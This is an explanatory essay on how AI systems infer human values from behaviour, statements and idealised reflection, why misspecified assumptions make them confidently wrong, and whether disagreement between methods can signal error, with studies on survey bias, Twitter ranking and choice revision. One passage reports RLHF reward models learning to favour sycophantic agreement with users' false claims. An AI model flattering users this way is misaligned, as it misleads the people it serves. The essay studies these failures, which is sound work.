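# Disagreement among value-inference methods as a sign that an AI's model of human values is wrong

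## How an AI can infer human values, and how the inference goes wrong

Value inference means working out what people value from evidence about them, so that an AI system can act on those values without anyone writing them out in advance. Writing them out is hard even for narrow tasks. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers would have to state how much keeping a distance from other cars matters compared with arriving sooner or keeping to the speed limit. Few people could put numbers on these trade-offs, but an AI can try to infer the numbers from how people drive.

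A value-inference method turns evidence about people's values into a value model, which ranks or scores possible outcomes. The evidence may be what people do, what they say, or what they would endorse after more thought. Every method assumes a link between its evidence and people's values, and where that assumption is false, the method may give a wrong answer with great confidence. One possible safeguard is to run several methods on the same question and treat divergence, meaning incompatible answers, as a sign that a value model may be wrong. How well this works depends on what each method assumes and how it fails.

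### Values as a reward function

Researchers usually write a value model as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A common simple form is

r(s) = θ · f(s)

where s is an outcome, f(s) is a list of its features expressed as numbers, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means that one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

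Suppose an AI buys snacks for someone and scores them on taste, healthiness and price. Crisps score 3, 0 and 2, and fruit scores 2, 1 and 2. If the shopper's weights are 1 for taste, 2 for healthiness and −0.5 for price, crisps come to 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 and fruit to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so fruit wins. If the weight on healthiness were 0, fruit would drop to 1 and crisps would win with 2. The AI knows the features and has to find the weights. In a chatbot, a neural network computes the score directly from the text and no one picks the features by hand, but the inference problem is the same. The features can also be wrong before inference starts. If the shopper cares about plastic waste and f(s), the list of feature scores, has no entry for it, no set of weights will be right.

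### Behavioural inference

The standard technique for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced as a formal problem in 2000. It starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that this search needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people with given rewards act.

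The strictest such model has people always taking the best action. A single slip then has probability zero and rules out the person's true reward function. Most work therefore uses the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/β)

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect from action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets the amount of noise. (Some papers multiply by β instead of dividing, so a large β means little noise.) With β at 1, a shopper for whom fruit is one point better buys fruit 73% of the time. The figure is 99% with β at 0.2 and 52% with β at 10. The AI starts with a range of candidate weights, each with a probability, and after each purchase it raises the probability of the weights that made the purchase likely.

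The linking assumption is that people's mistakes are random and that more serious mistakes are rarer. Human mistakes are more systematic than that. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount the future in ways the standard models do not allow for, and that people are often sensitive to risk where the models assume they are neutral. Some departures from the models do little damage. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a proof that the noisily rational model is robust to many kinds of false assumption, whereas the model of perfect choice is robust to none.

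A typical failure is to misjudge which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap, plain packet with more peanuts in it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. When Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, the median error did no harm, because the robot still chose the same plan. In the worst class of cases, though, the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had, judged by their true reward function, and the robot shifted its estimate strongly towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

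Another difficulty is that people are often still learning the task an AI observes them doing. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that the person improves over time, which is a weaker assumption than near-optimal behaviour. They prove that some inference procedures have guarantees under this assumption and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

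### Stated preferences

An AI can also ask. People can rate outcomes, compare two of them, or simply state what they want. Comparisons matter most in practice, because developers use them to train chatbots in a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback: raters see two responses and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model,

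P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is the noisily rational model again, with two options and β equal to 1. Milli extends the model to spoken instructions, physical corrections and even switching a robot off, treating each as a roughly rational choice among the things the person could have said or done.

This assumes that the odds of a judgement depend only on how much better one option is. But raters also respond to other things, such as whether a response agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which a user states something false. They proved that if raters lean, on average, towards responses that endorse the mistake, the learned reward will favour such responses too, even with unlimited data. To find out how common this is, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses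 to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, a system that picked the highest-scoring of several responses agreed with the user's mistake more often as the number of responses grew.

Plain statements can also mislead, because a person may ask for something out of a mistaken belief. Idealisation is meant to allow for such mistakes.

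### Idealisation

Idealisation takes a person's values to be what they would endorse with more knowledge, time or reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to humanity as a whole. It is what would be "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be, and it counts only to the extent that different people's extrapolated wishes agree.

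Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the idea more precise. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, the proposal is to take a mathematical model of a single human brain, specify an environment in which that brain can spend centuries reflecting on what is good, and adopt whatever utility function it arrives at. This defines the utility function without making it computable in practice, much as one can define the number of primes below some enormous number without being able to count them. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

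Extrapolation uses a detailed model of the person's mind and facts that the person lacks as evidence of their values. It assumes that correcting errors of fact and reasoning leaves the person's values in place, which some philosophers dispute. The assumption looks safe in the example of Fred and the boxes because the corrected Fred differs from the real one by a single fact. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and the typical failure occurs when this distance is large. He imagines far-future selves who will probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive today can follow. The present-day person can't tell whether those future selves have learned something important or the extrapolation has drifted.

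### Noise, underdetermination and misspecification

A wrong or uncertain value model can have three different causes, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

Noise is random error, and it averages out. If the shopper really gives healthiness a weight of 2 and is noisily rational, crisps may by chance make up most of the first five purchases, but practically never most of the first hundred.

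Underdetermination means that several value models fit the data equally well. Some of it is harmless. For example, adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. But if a shopper always buys apples, and apples are both the healthiest snack and the cheapest, an AI cannot tell from the purchases whether the reason is health or price. More purchases under the same conditions would not help, but seeing what the shopper buys when apples cost more than crisps might. An AI that reasons correctly can tell that the question is unresolved, because its probabilities remain spread over both explanations.

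Misspecification, a false assumption about how evidence relates to values, produces no such warning. Suppose the shopper gives healthiness a weight of 2, but shops when hungry and passes the crisps on the way to the till, and so buys crisps 60% of the time. The AI assumes noisy rationality with β at 1 and considers two hypotheses, equally likely at the start: a weight of 2, which makes fruit one point better than crisps, and a weight of 0, which makes crisps one point better than fruit. Each purchase of crisps multiplies the odds for the wrong hypothesis by e, about 2.7, and each purchase of fruit divides them by the same number. If six in every ten purchases are crisps, the odds that the shopper does not care about health are about 7 to 1 after ten purchases, about 22,000 to 1 after fifty, and nearly 500 million to 1 after a hundred.

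A weight of 0 predicts crisps 73% of the time, not 60%, so an AI with only two hypotheses might notice the poor fit. If the AI can choose any weight, it will settle on about 0.6, which predicts 60% exactly. The value model then fits the purchases perfectly while still ranking crisps above fruit, so nothing in the purchases shows that anything is wrong.

Simulations suggest that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harms an AI's inference more than the person's irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares an AI that knows in what way a simulated person is irrational with one that always assumes noisy rationality. It reports that the wrong assumption impaired inference far more than differences between types of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off, and the AI concludes that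 the nearby reward must be worth about as much as the larger one.

Comparisons can mislead in the same way even when the majority of raters is right about every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. C's flaws are obvious next to B, but A's merits take effort to notice. Raters therefore prefer B to C 88% of the time, but prefer A to B, and A to C, only 60% of the time. The majority is right about each pair, but the Bradley–Terry model treats A's narrow win over C as a small gap in value and B's wide win over C as a large one, so it ranks B above A. Even unlimited labels of the same kind would produce this ranking.

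### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

A better behavioural model, one that allows for influences such as hunger and short-sightedness, could help, but an AI cannot determine both that model and the person's values from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The AI sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One example is the planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. Observing behaviour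 therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose one shopper has reward R, with fruit at 3 and crisps at 2, and is perfectly rational, always taking the option with the highest reward. Another has reward −R, with fruit at −3 and crisps at −2, and is perfectly anti-rational, always taking the option with the lowest. Both buy fruit, and they will make the same choice as each other whatever is on offer, yet a helpful AI should bring fruit to the first and crisps to the second. Varying the circumstances, which resolved the case of the apples, does not distinguish these two shoppers. The problem remains even if the AI can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start.

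An AI cannot rule out the anti-rational explanation just by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for the rational shopper into one for the anti-rational shopper, so the two are about equally simple. Some empty explanations are simpler than any sensible one, such as that a person values nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they value performing exactly the actions they perform. A sensible account of a real person takes a long program because it has to specify how strong each of their biases is and when it operates. This last step is an informal argument, not a proof, and the whole result assumes a programming language in which operations such as negation take little code.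 Neither qualification helps the AI much, since a minus sign is short in any ordinary language. Christiano took a different approach and reached a similar view, arguing that inferring a person's goals would remain hard even with unlimited data and computing power.

People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable aim or an obvious error, and that people did not learn these assumptions from watching behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that someone has to build them into the AI. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it is false for people.

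This problem is the main reason to bring in a second kind of evidence, and it is the starting point for Armstrong's later comparison of the methods. The theorem still applies to what people say, because speech is behaviour too, and a thoroughly anti-rational shopper would also misreport what they like. An AI can use a remark such as "I would rather eat fruit" to tell the two shoppers apart only if it assumes that people's statements usually reflect their values. That assumption is separate from the one about purchases, so one can be false while the other holds.

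Milli studies temptation in a setting where people first decide which options to leave open to themselves and later choose among those options. She proves that an AI cannot recover the preferences they had before being tempted if it treats them as rational and ignores temptation. If it also learns which sets of options they would rather face, and assumes that they foresee their own weakness, it can recover those preferences efficiently. For the hungry shopper, that evidence might be a shopping list written after breakfast that leaves out crisps.

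## The argument for running several methods side by side

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her statements may be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour may be just as confident that she prefers cake. Alice may talk about toast only to impress her friends, which the first method doesn't account for. Or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake in weak moments, which the second fails to model. These facts don't show which explanation is true, but at least one method is confidently wrong.

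An AI that used only one of the methods would have had no reason to suspect this. Using both reveals the problem, but the AI can't simply pool the two answers in the usual statistical way. Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying the probabilities that each gives to a hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose Alice's favourite could be toast, cake or pasta, each equally likely at the start. Her statements give toast 95%, pasta 4.9% and cake 0.1%. Her behaviour gives cake 95%, pasta 4.9% and toast 0.1%. Multiplying and rescaling gives pasta 56%, and toast and cake 22% each, so the AI now favours a dish that was unlikely according to both methods.

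Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when a false assumption causes the conflict, every hypothesis fits at least one source badly, and rescaling is likely to produce garbage. They want the AI to retreat to uncertainty instead, and propose an algorithm for this.

### Whether a theory of values has to come first

The idea of comparing methods goes back to a debate that Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem about planners and rewards, started in 2018. He sorted the practical proposals into four classes. Some rely on what people do and assume that they act more or less rationally. On this assumption, Garry Kasparov was trying to beat the chess computer Deep Blue, rather than trying to lose and playing brilliantly by accident. Some rely on what people say they value. Others treat emotions such as regret, surprise and joy as signs of what a person really wanted. The rest, such as Yudkowsky's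 coherent extrapolated volition and Christiano's long reflection, specify a procedure for constructing a person's values.

Armstrong argued that such different methods should agree in everyday life because the things they measure go together there. For example, someone who regrets a choice will usually complain about it and avoid it next time. He compared the methods to weather instruments in a town that only ever has bright sun or snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are different things, but in that town you can infer the others from any one of them. You can no longer do so once there is rain or a dull, cloudy day.

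A powerful AI could make life very different from today's, and people would often want it to. A world without absolute poverty, for example, would be very unlike the one in which the methods agreed. Inferring people's values from behaviour, statements, regret or idealisation might then give different answers. Armstrong thought it would be a mistake to ask at that stage which method to follow. Once the methods no longer agree, their results give no reason to think that any of them tracks something deeper, and choosing between them requires a standard for what counts as getting someone's values right.

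The methods also fail in ordinary situations. Some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose in 1919, so their play was a poor guide to their skill or ambition. People in a courtroom or a political debate do not always say what they think, and people choose to watch films that frighten them. Most of us spot these exceptions easily, but no one has a clear rule for identifying them, and people disagree about particular cases. Developers could patch each method for every exception they know of, and then correct those patches, but they would be relying throughout on inconsistent human judgements. Armstrong concluded that the right response was to develop a better theory of what human values are.

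Wei Dai objected that one of the methods might already supply the standard, since the idealised people in Christiano's long reflection would be trying to work out what it is. Armstrong replied that he could already name ways the process could go wrong, such as social pressure among the idealised people or an environment that gradually twists them, and that a procedure with known ways of failing cannot define success. If he is right, idealisation is another method whose results can disagree with the others, and there is no special reason to let it settle those disagreements.

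In the Alignment Newsletter's *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*, Rohin Shah agreed that developers should not mix and match methods to infer one fixed set of preferences for an AI to optimise over the long term. But he suspected that a theory of values would face the same objection, because it too would suit present circumstances and miss future changes. He preferred AI systems that do not pursue a fixed goal of this kind at all. Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, again argued that alignment requires a better understanding of values. Shah answered that he and his friends are all confused about human values and still more or less aligned with one another. Worley thought this worked only because friends have limited power, and that a much more capable agent would magnify any gap between the values it had inferred and the real ones. Shah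 replied that Worley had asserted this without arguing for it.

David Manheim's reply to Armstrong comes closest to proposing that methods be run side by side. He suggested that several approaches that fail in different ways would probably represent a person's preferences better than one coherent approach, and would limit the damage from false assumptions. Armstrong agreed, but asked what counts as a failure, since without a theory of what the methods are meant to measure, people have only vague intuitions to go on. Manheim still expected an average of contradictory models to do better than any single one, unless there was a correct and coherent answer to find. He said that for most estimation questions he would bet on the average of fifty untrained people over one outstanding forecaster.

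Manheim was mainly defending averages, but an average hides the disagreement that makes Alice's case informative. If one method scores toast at 10 and cake at 0 and another does the reverse, each food averages 5, the same as for someone who is indifferent. To use the methods as an alarm, the AI has to keep their answers separate and compare them. Armstrong's question is also a less serious problem for an alarm than for an average, because no one needs a theory of values to see that "toast" and "cake" are incompatible answers to the same question. A theory becomes necessary afterwards, to determine which method failed and why.

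Armstrong took up that later step in section 3.3 of his 2019 research agenda. The agenda aims to build a utility function out of a person's "partial preferences", the comparisons they make within their mental model of a situation, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. Armstrong observed that statements, behaviour and long reflection often agree with this utility function and with each other, but that all of them fail. He warned that developers who patch a method until they can think of no more problems have probably only reached the limit of their foresight, and that an AI with only their patches cannot handle the problems they missed. He therefore wanted developers to explain each divergence before patching the method. For instance, he explained lying as a gap between a person's statement and their internal model, and a drift in values during long reflection as a failure to combine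 their preferences properly.

Ignoring everything Alice says about food would be a crude patch, because it would also discard her sincere remarks. If the explanation is that she exaggerates her liking for toast when she is with friends, the AI should discount what she says in company and trust what she says in private. It can then apply the same reasoning to her remarks about books or holidays.

Armstrong later applied the idea to AI systems themselves. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Because the face and the word always match, the AI doesn't need to know which one its reward depends on. Once it can change the words, it encounters unsmiling faces marked "happy", and the two interpretations of its reward conflict.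 Armstrong wants the AI to notice at this point that features it had treated as one no longer match, and to produce several candidate rewards instead of keeping whichever one it happened to learn.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using divergence as a warning needs five premises:

1. The methods aim at one target, which is what the person values.
2. Each method can be wrong without showing it from the inside.
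3. Incompatible verdicts on one question cannot all be right.
4. The methods' serious errors are independent enough to appear as divergence.
5. Once a divergence appears, the AI can do something better than carry on.

Disagreement between methods is a sign of error only if the methods have a common target. If Alice's statements express the person she would like to be and her choices express what she enjoys, both methods may be accurate, and their disagreement would reflect a difference within Alice rather than an error in the value model. Armstrong himself said in the AXRP interview that there is no "true essence of human value out there" for an AI to find. Some economists have similar doubts. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise treating odd choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on if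 they had reasoned correctly.

A weaker form of the premise holds despite these doubts. An assistant ordering lunch for Alice has to choose a dish, and both methods produce an answer whether or not she has one true preference. But an answer is then wrong only if it is a poor basis for ordering, and someone still has to decide what counts as poor. This is a version of Armstrong's question about failure.

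There is much more evidence for the premise that a method can be wrong without showing it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already pointed out the problem that the hungry shopper illustrates. In experiments reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models that learned from noisy comparisons remained highly accurate on held-out comparisons, but the AI trained on them behaved much worse. In situations from the reward models' training data, a standard distance measure even placed these faulty rewards closer to the true reward than rewards learned without noise. The faults mattered only when the AI, in seeking a high score, reached situations that the training data had not covered.

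Small false assumptions can be enough to cause serious harm. People choose some things for their own sake and others because they lead to something else, and a standard algorithm for learning from choices confuses the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, even slight confusion of this kind produces an AI whose behaviour earns a negative reward by the person's own values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a more general result for an idealised setting in which researchers use an imperfect description of human values to screen out dangerous value functions. Any nontrivial error in the description lets some catastrophic ones through, although a second theorem suggests that more error is tolerable if people regard many different outcomes as perfect.

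If this premise were false, and each method's errors could be detected from that method alone, a second method might still add information, but no one would need it to reveal those errors.

Incompatible verdicts cannot all be right if they answer the same question. Alice may want toast on weekdays and cake on birthdays, so a method that uses only birthday data does not contradict one that predicts what she wants on Tuesdays. Two reward functions that differ only in scale do not conflict either. Uncertain verdicts may also be compatible: if her statements make toast 60% likely and her behaviour makes it 40% likely, each figure may be a fair reading of limited evidence, and more evidence may bring them together. In the original example, the methods contradict each other because both give nearly certain answers. Apparent disagreement is weak evidence of false assumptions when the questions differ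 or the confidence is low.

The independence premise can fail. Suppose Alice's friends are present both when she talks about food and when she orders it, and she asks for toast and eats it to impress them. A method trained on her remarks and another trained on her restaurant bills will both infer that she prefers toast, and neither will have data on the cake she eats at home. The same influence has biased both sources in the same direction, so comparing the methods won't reveal the error. If most serious errors are like this, comparison will miss most of the cases that matter, and the methods' agreement may give people false confidence.

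Krasheninnikov and colleagues base one of their design goals on an optimistic version of this premise. They assume that each weight in a reward function may be wrong, and that the two methods' mistakes on a given feature are independent. If mistakes are also rare, then wherever the two methods give a feature different weights, one of the weights is probably right. A given pair of methods may not fail in this way.

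The last premise is that an AI can respond usefully to a divergence it detects. It might ask the person, postpone the decision, or choose an action that is acceptable on either view. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives some general support for asking. Earlier work had shown that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning more about the world before it acts, if it gives up nothing to get the information. The paper proves a parallel result for an agent that refines its own values, as long as the refinement doesn't take too much time or other resources. An AI that asks about someone else's values is in a somewhat different position, because its questions take up that person's time and may influence the answer.

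This premise can fail when caution causes too much delay or prevents action. Krasheninnikov and colleagues observe that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they wanted their walls painted before it would bake a cake. Manheim suggested a stricter rule, a kind of moral congress in which an action needs a supermajority across preferences gathered from different groups by different methods, but conceded that it might not allow any action at all. If delay is as harmful as a mistake and no compromise is available, the AI gains nothing by discovering that the methods disagree.

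### What an AI may conclude from a divergence

Given the first and third premises, if confident methods disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Alice's words and her meals fit the story about impressing friends and the story about weak moments equally well, and a different method is wrong in each story.

An AI that settles the disagreement by trusting whichever method predicts better could still be wrong about a person's values. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran an online experiment that resembles Alice's case. Subjects wrote instructions describing their risk preferences and also made a series of choices between pairs of lotteries. On average, an AI agent given the choices predicted what subjects chose more accurately than one given the instructions. This result is useful for predicting choices, but it can't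 show that choices are the better guide to values, because the test itself consisted of choices. By the same test, a method that correctly predicts that Alice will eat cake would score higher even if she always regretted eating it.

Both methods may also be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example in which Alice's assistant must book one of four flights: $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. She has said she wants the shortest flight, so one reward function counts an hour as nine times as bad as a dollar and ranks the $9 flight highest. In the past she has usually bought cheaper flights, so the other counts a dollar as nine times as bad as an hour and ranks the $1 flight highest. If she minds an hour and a dollar equally, the best choice is the $2 flight. Neither reward function ranks it highest, so an assistant that assumed one of them must be right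 would never book it.

Agreement supports an even weaker conclusion than disagreement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be fully correct, but if they agree completely, logic does not rule out any score, from every answer right to every answer wrong. Agreement can still be evidence that the methods are right, but its strength depends on how independent their errors are, which cannot be determined by logic alone.

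A small set of real judgements shows both limits. In Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, two graders assess 25 pairs of chatbot answers, saying each time whether the first answer is better, the second is better or they tie. One grader is the language model GPT-4, and the other is the combined vote of the people who created the benchmark. They agree on 16 pairs and disagree on 9. The published counts also compare each grader with a majority of human experts, which makes it possible to work out how often each was right by that standard:

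| | Pairs | How the graders compare with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Graders disagree | 9 | One grader matches on 3, the other on 4, neither on 2 |
| Graders agree | 16 | Both match on 11, neither on 5 |

Someone who saw only the graders' answers would have known that each of the 9 disagreements contained a mistake, but not which grader was wrong, or that both were wrong in 2 cases. They would have had no reason to suspect the 5 pairs on which the graders agreed with each other but not with the experts.

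The experts are fallible too. People who judge pairs from this benchmark agree with one another only about 80% of the time, and Corrada-Emmanuel notes that evaluators can include an answer key in the comparison as one more grader. If the key disagrees with all the other graders, either the graders or the key may be wrong, and there may be no correct key.

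## How far behaviour, statements and reflection diverge in people

Alice and her avocado toast are invented, but economists have spent decades measuring how often, and by how much, real people's words and choices conflict, mostly to find out how far they can trust surveys. More recently, researchers have compared social media feeds with what users say they want to see, and have shown people their own inconsistent choices to find out which ones they would change.

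### What people say they would pay and what they do pay

Governments sometimes need to know how much people value things that have no market price, such as a cleaner river. Economists ask people what they would pay, and the answers tend to be higher than what people pay when the money is real. This gap is called hypothetical bias. To measure it, researchers pick a good they can sell, ask some participants what they would pay for it, and have others (or the same people on another occasion) pay real money. The usual measure is the ratio of the stated amount to the amount paid.

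*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) combined the results of 131 studies and found that people said they would pay about twice what they really paid. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, also found a factor of two.

The typical gap may be smaller than these averages suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers only studies that obtained the hypothetical and real amounts by the same method. Across the 83 observations from these 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35. A small number of ratios were much larger, and such outliers can pull an average far above the median. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8 have a median of 1.35 and an average of 2.65. An AI that halved every stated amount, on the assumption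 that people overstate by a factor of two, would have overcorrected in at least half of the 83 observations.

If people overstated what they would pay for every good by the same factor, their ranking of the goods would stay the same. Suppose someone says they would pay £20 for a concert ticket and £12 for a book, but would really pay £10 and £6. Both sets of figures put the concert first. But if each cost £8, an AI relying on the stated figures would buy both, while the person would buy only the ticket. In practice the factor varies, partly with whether the good is public, like a park, or private, like a book. Someone who triples their figure for the park but barely inflates their figure for the book may rank the park first in a survey and the book first when paying.

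Better survey design can narrow the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Penn and Hu found that four techniques help explain and reduce it: having people choose among priced options instead of naming an amount, warning them that respondents tend to overstate (a warning economists call "cheap talk"), persuading them that their answers may have real consequences, and asking afterwards how certain they are. By convention, all this work treats the real payment as the correct figure, and the studies don't test whether it is.

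### What feeds show and what users ask for

Social media companies infer users' preferences from their behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, tested whether users wanted to see the tweets this kind of ranking picked.

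The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each user, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in one random order and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

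People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may simply reflect a taste for angry accounts. Comparing the feed with the latest tweets from followed accounts, in chronological order, allows for that. But users might also prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts and have no way to request them from Twitter. Only the question about each tweet could show whether they did.

Twitter's algorithm picked tweets that were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents by 0.24 each. Its picks also left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, but earlier randomised experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. An AI that inferred preferences from time spent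 would conclude that users want the ranked feed, but their own answers about political tweets do not support this.

This doesn't necessarily show that each person contradicted themselves. The participants gave the answers themselves, but the ranking came from predictions about them, which can be wrong even for someone who is consistent. The answers aren't a safe replacement for the ranking either. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets that users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown users more of what they already agreed with.

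Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modelled how such a gap can arise. In their model, a user has an impulsive System 1 and a reflective System 2, and System 1 can keep the user scrolling when System 2 would rather stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each post takes a minute to read and that System 2 values a minute spent elsewhere at 2. In one feed the posts are worth 5 each, and the user reads ten, stops, and is 30 better off. In another the posts are worth only 1 each but are hard to stop reading, and the user reads forty and is 40 worse off. A platform that maximises time spent will choose the second feed. As Milli and colleagues note, Kleinberg and his co-authors also suggest ways for a platform to find out whether it is serving impulses at the expense of reflective value.

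### Choices before and after reflection

People may answer a survey with the first thing that comes to mind, so the comparisons so far are weak evidence about idealisation. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) came closer to measuring it in *When Choices Are Mistakes* by asking people whether they stood by choices that broke their own rules.

The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, first considered six rules, or axioms, from the theory of rational choice. For each rule, they could have it determine their choice or make the choice themselves, with real money at stake. They then chose among lotteries. Finally, whenever a choice broke a rule they had adopted, they saw the two side by side and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged.

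Under one of these rules, taking away an option that you did not choose should not change your choice. In an example from the experiment, a subject who has adopted this rule can choose a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6, or a 20% chance of $7, and picks the $10 lottery. When the $7 lottery is removed, the subject picks the $6 one instead. The choice changes even though the $7 lottery is plainly worse than the $10 one.

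On average about 85% of subjects adopted a given rule. Only about 10% adopted "control" rules with the opposite content, so people were not just agreeing with whatever they saw. But adopting a rule did not help them keep to it. Subjects who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time and those who had not broke it 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. When they saw the conflict, they changed the choice in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. The results varied a great deal from rule to rule:

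| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when the question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Same choice when an unchosen option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Same choice when a part common to both lotteries is swapped for another | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
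| Same choice when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of questions. The rule about better chances accounts for 41% of the violations and has the lowest rate of revision. If each rule counted equally, subjects would have changed their choice in 57% of cases. Subjects may also have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. When they had to pay $1 to make their own choice, in another version of the experiment, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

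Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found a similar rate of revision using a different method. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices, and described the same investments in different ways, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as the equivalent single-stage gamble. When a student's answers conflicted, they asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. They asked the same question about some pairs of consistent answers, to check that students were not changing their minds just because they had been asked.

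The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs and 1.9% of the consistent ones. The share of possible conflicts that actually occurred fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. One kind of conflict, in which students chose differently after turning down a safe investment than when they had never faced that decision, was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%).

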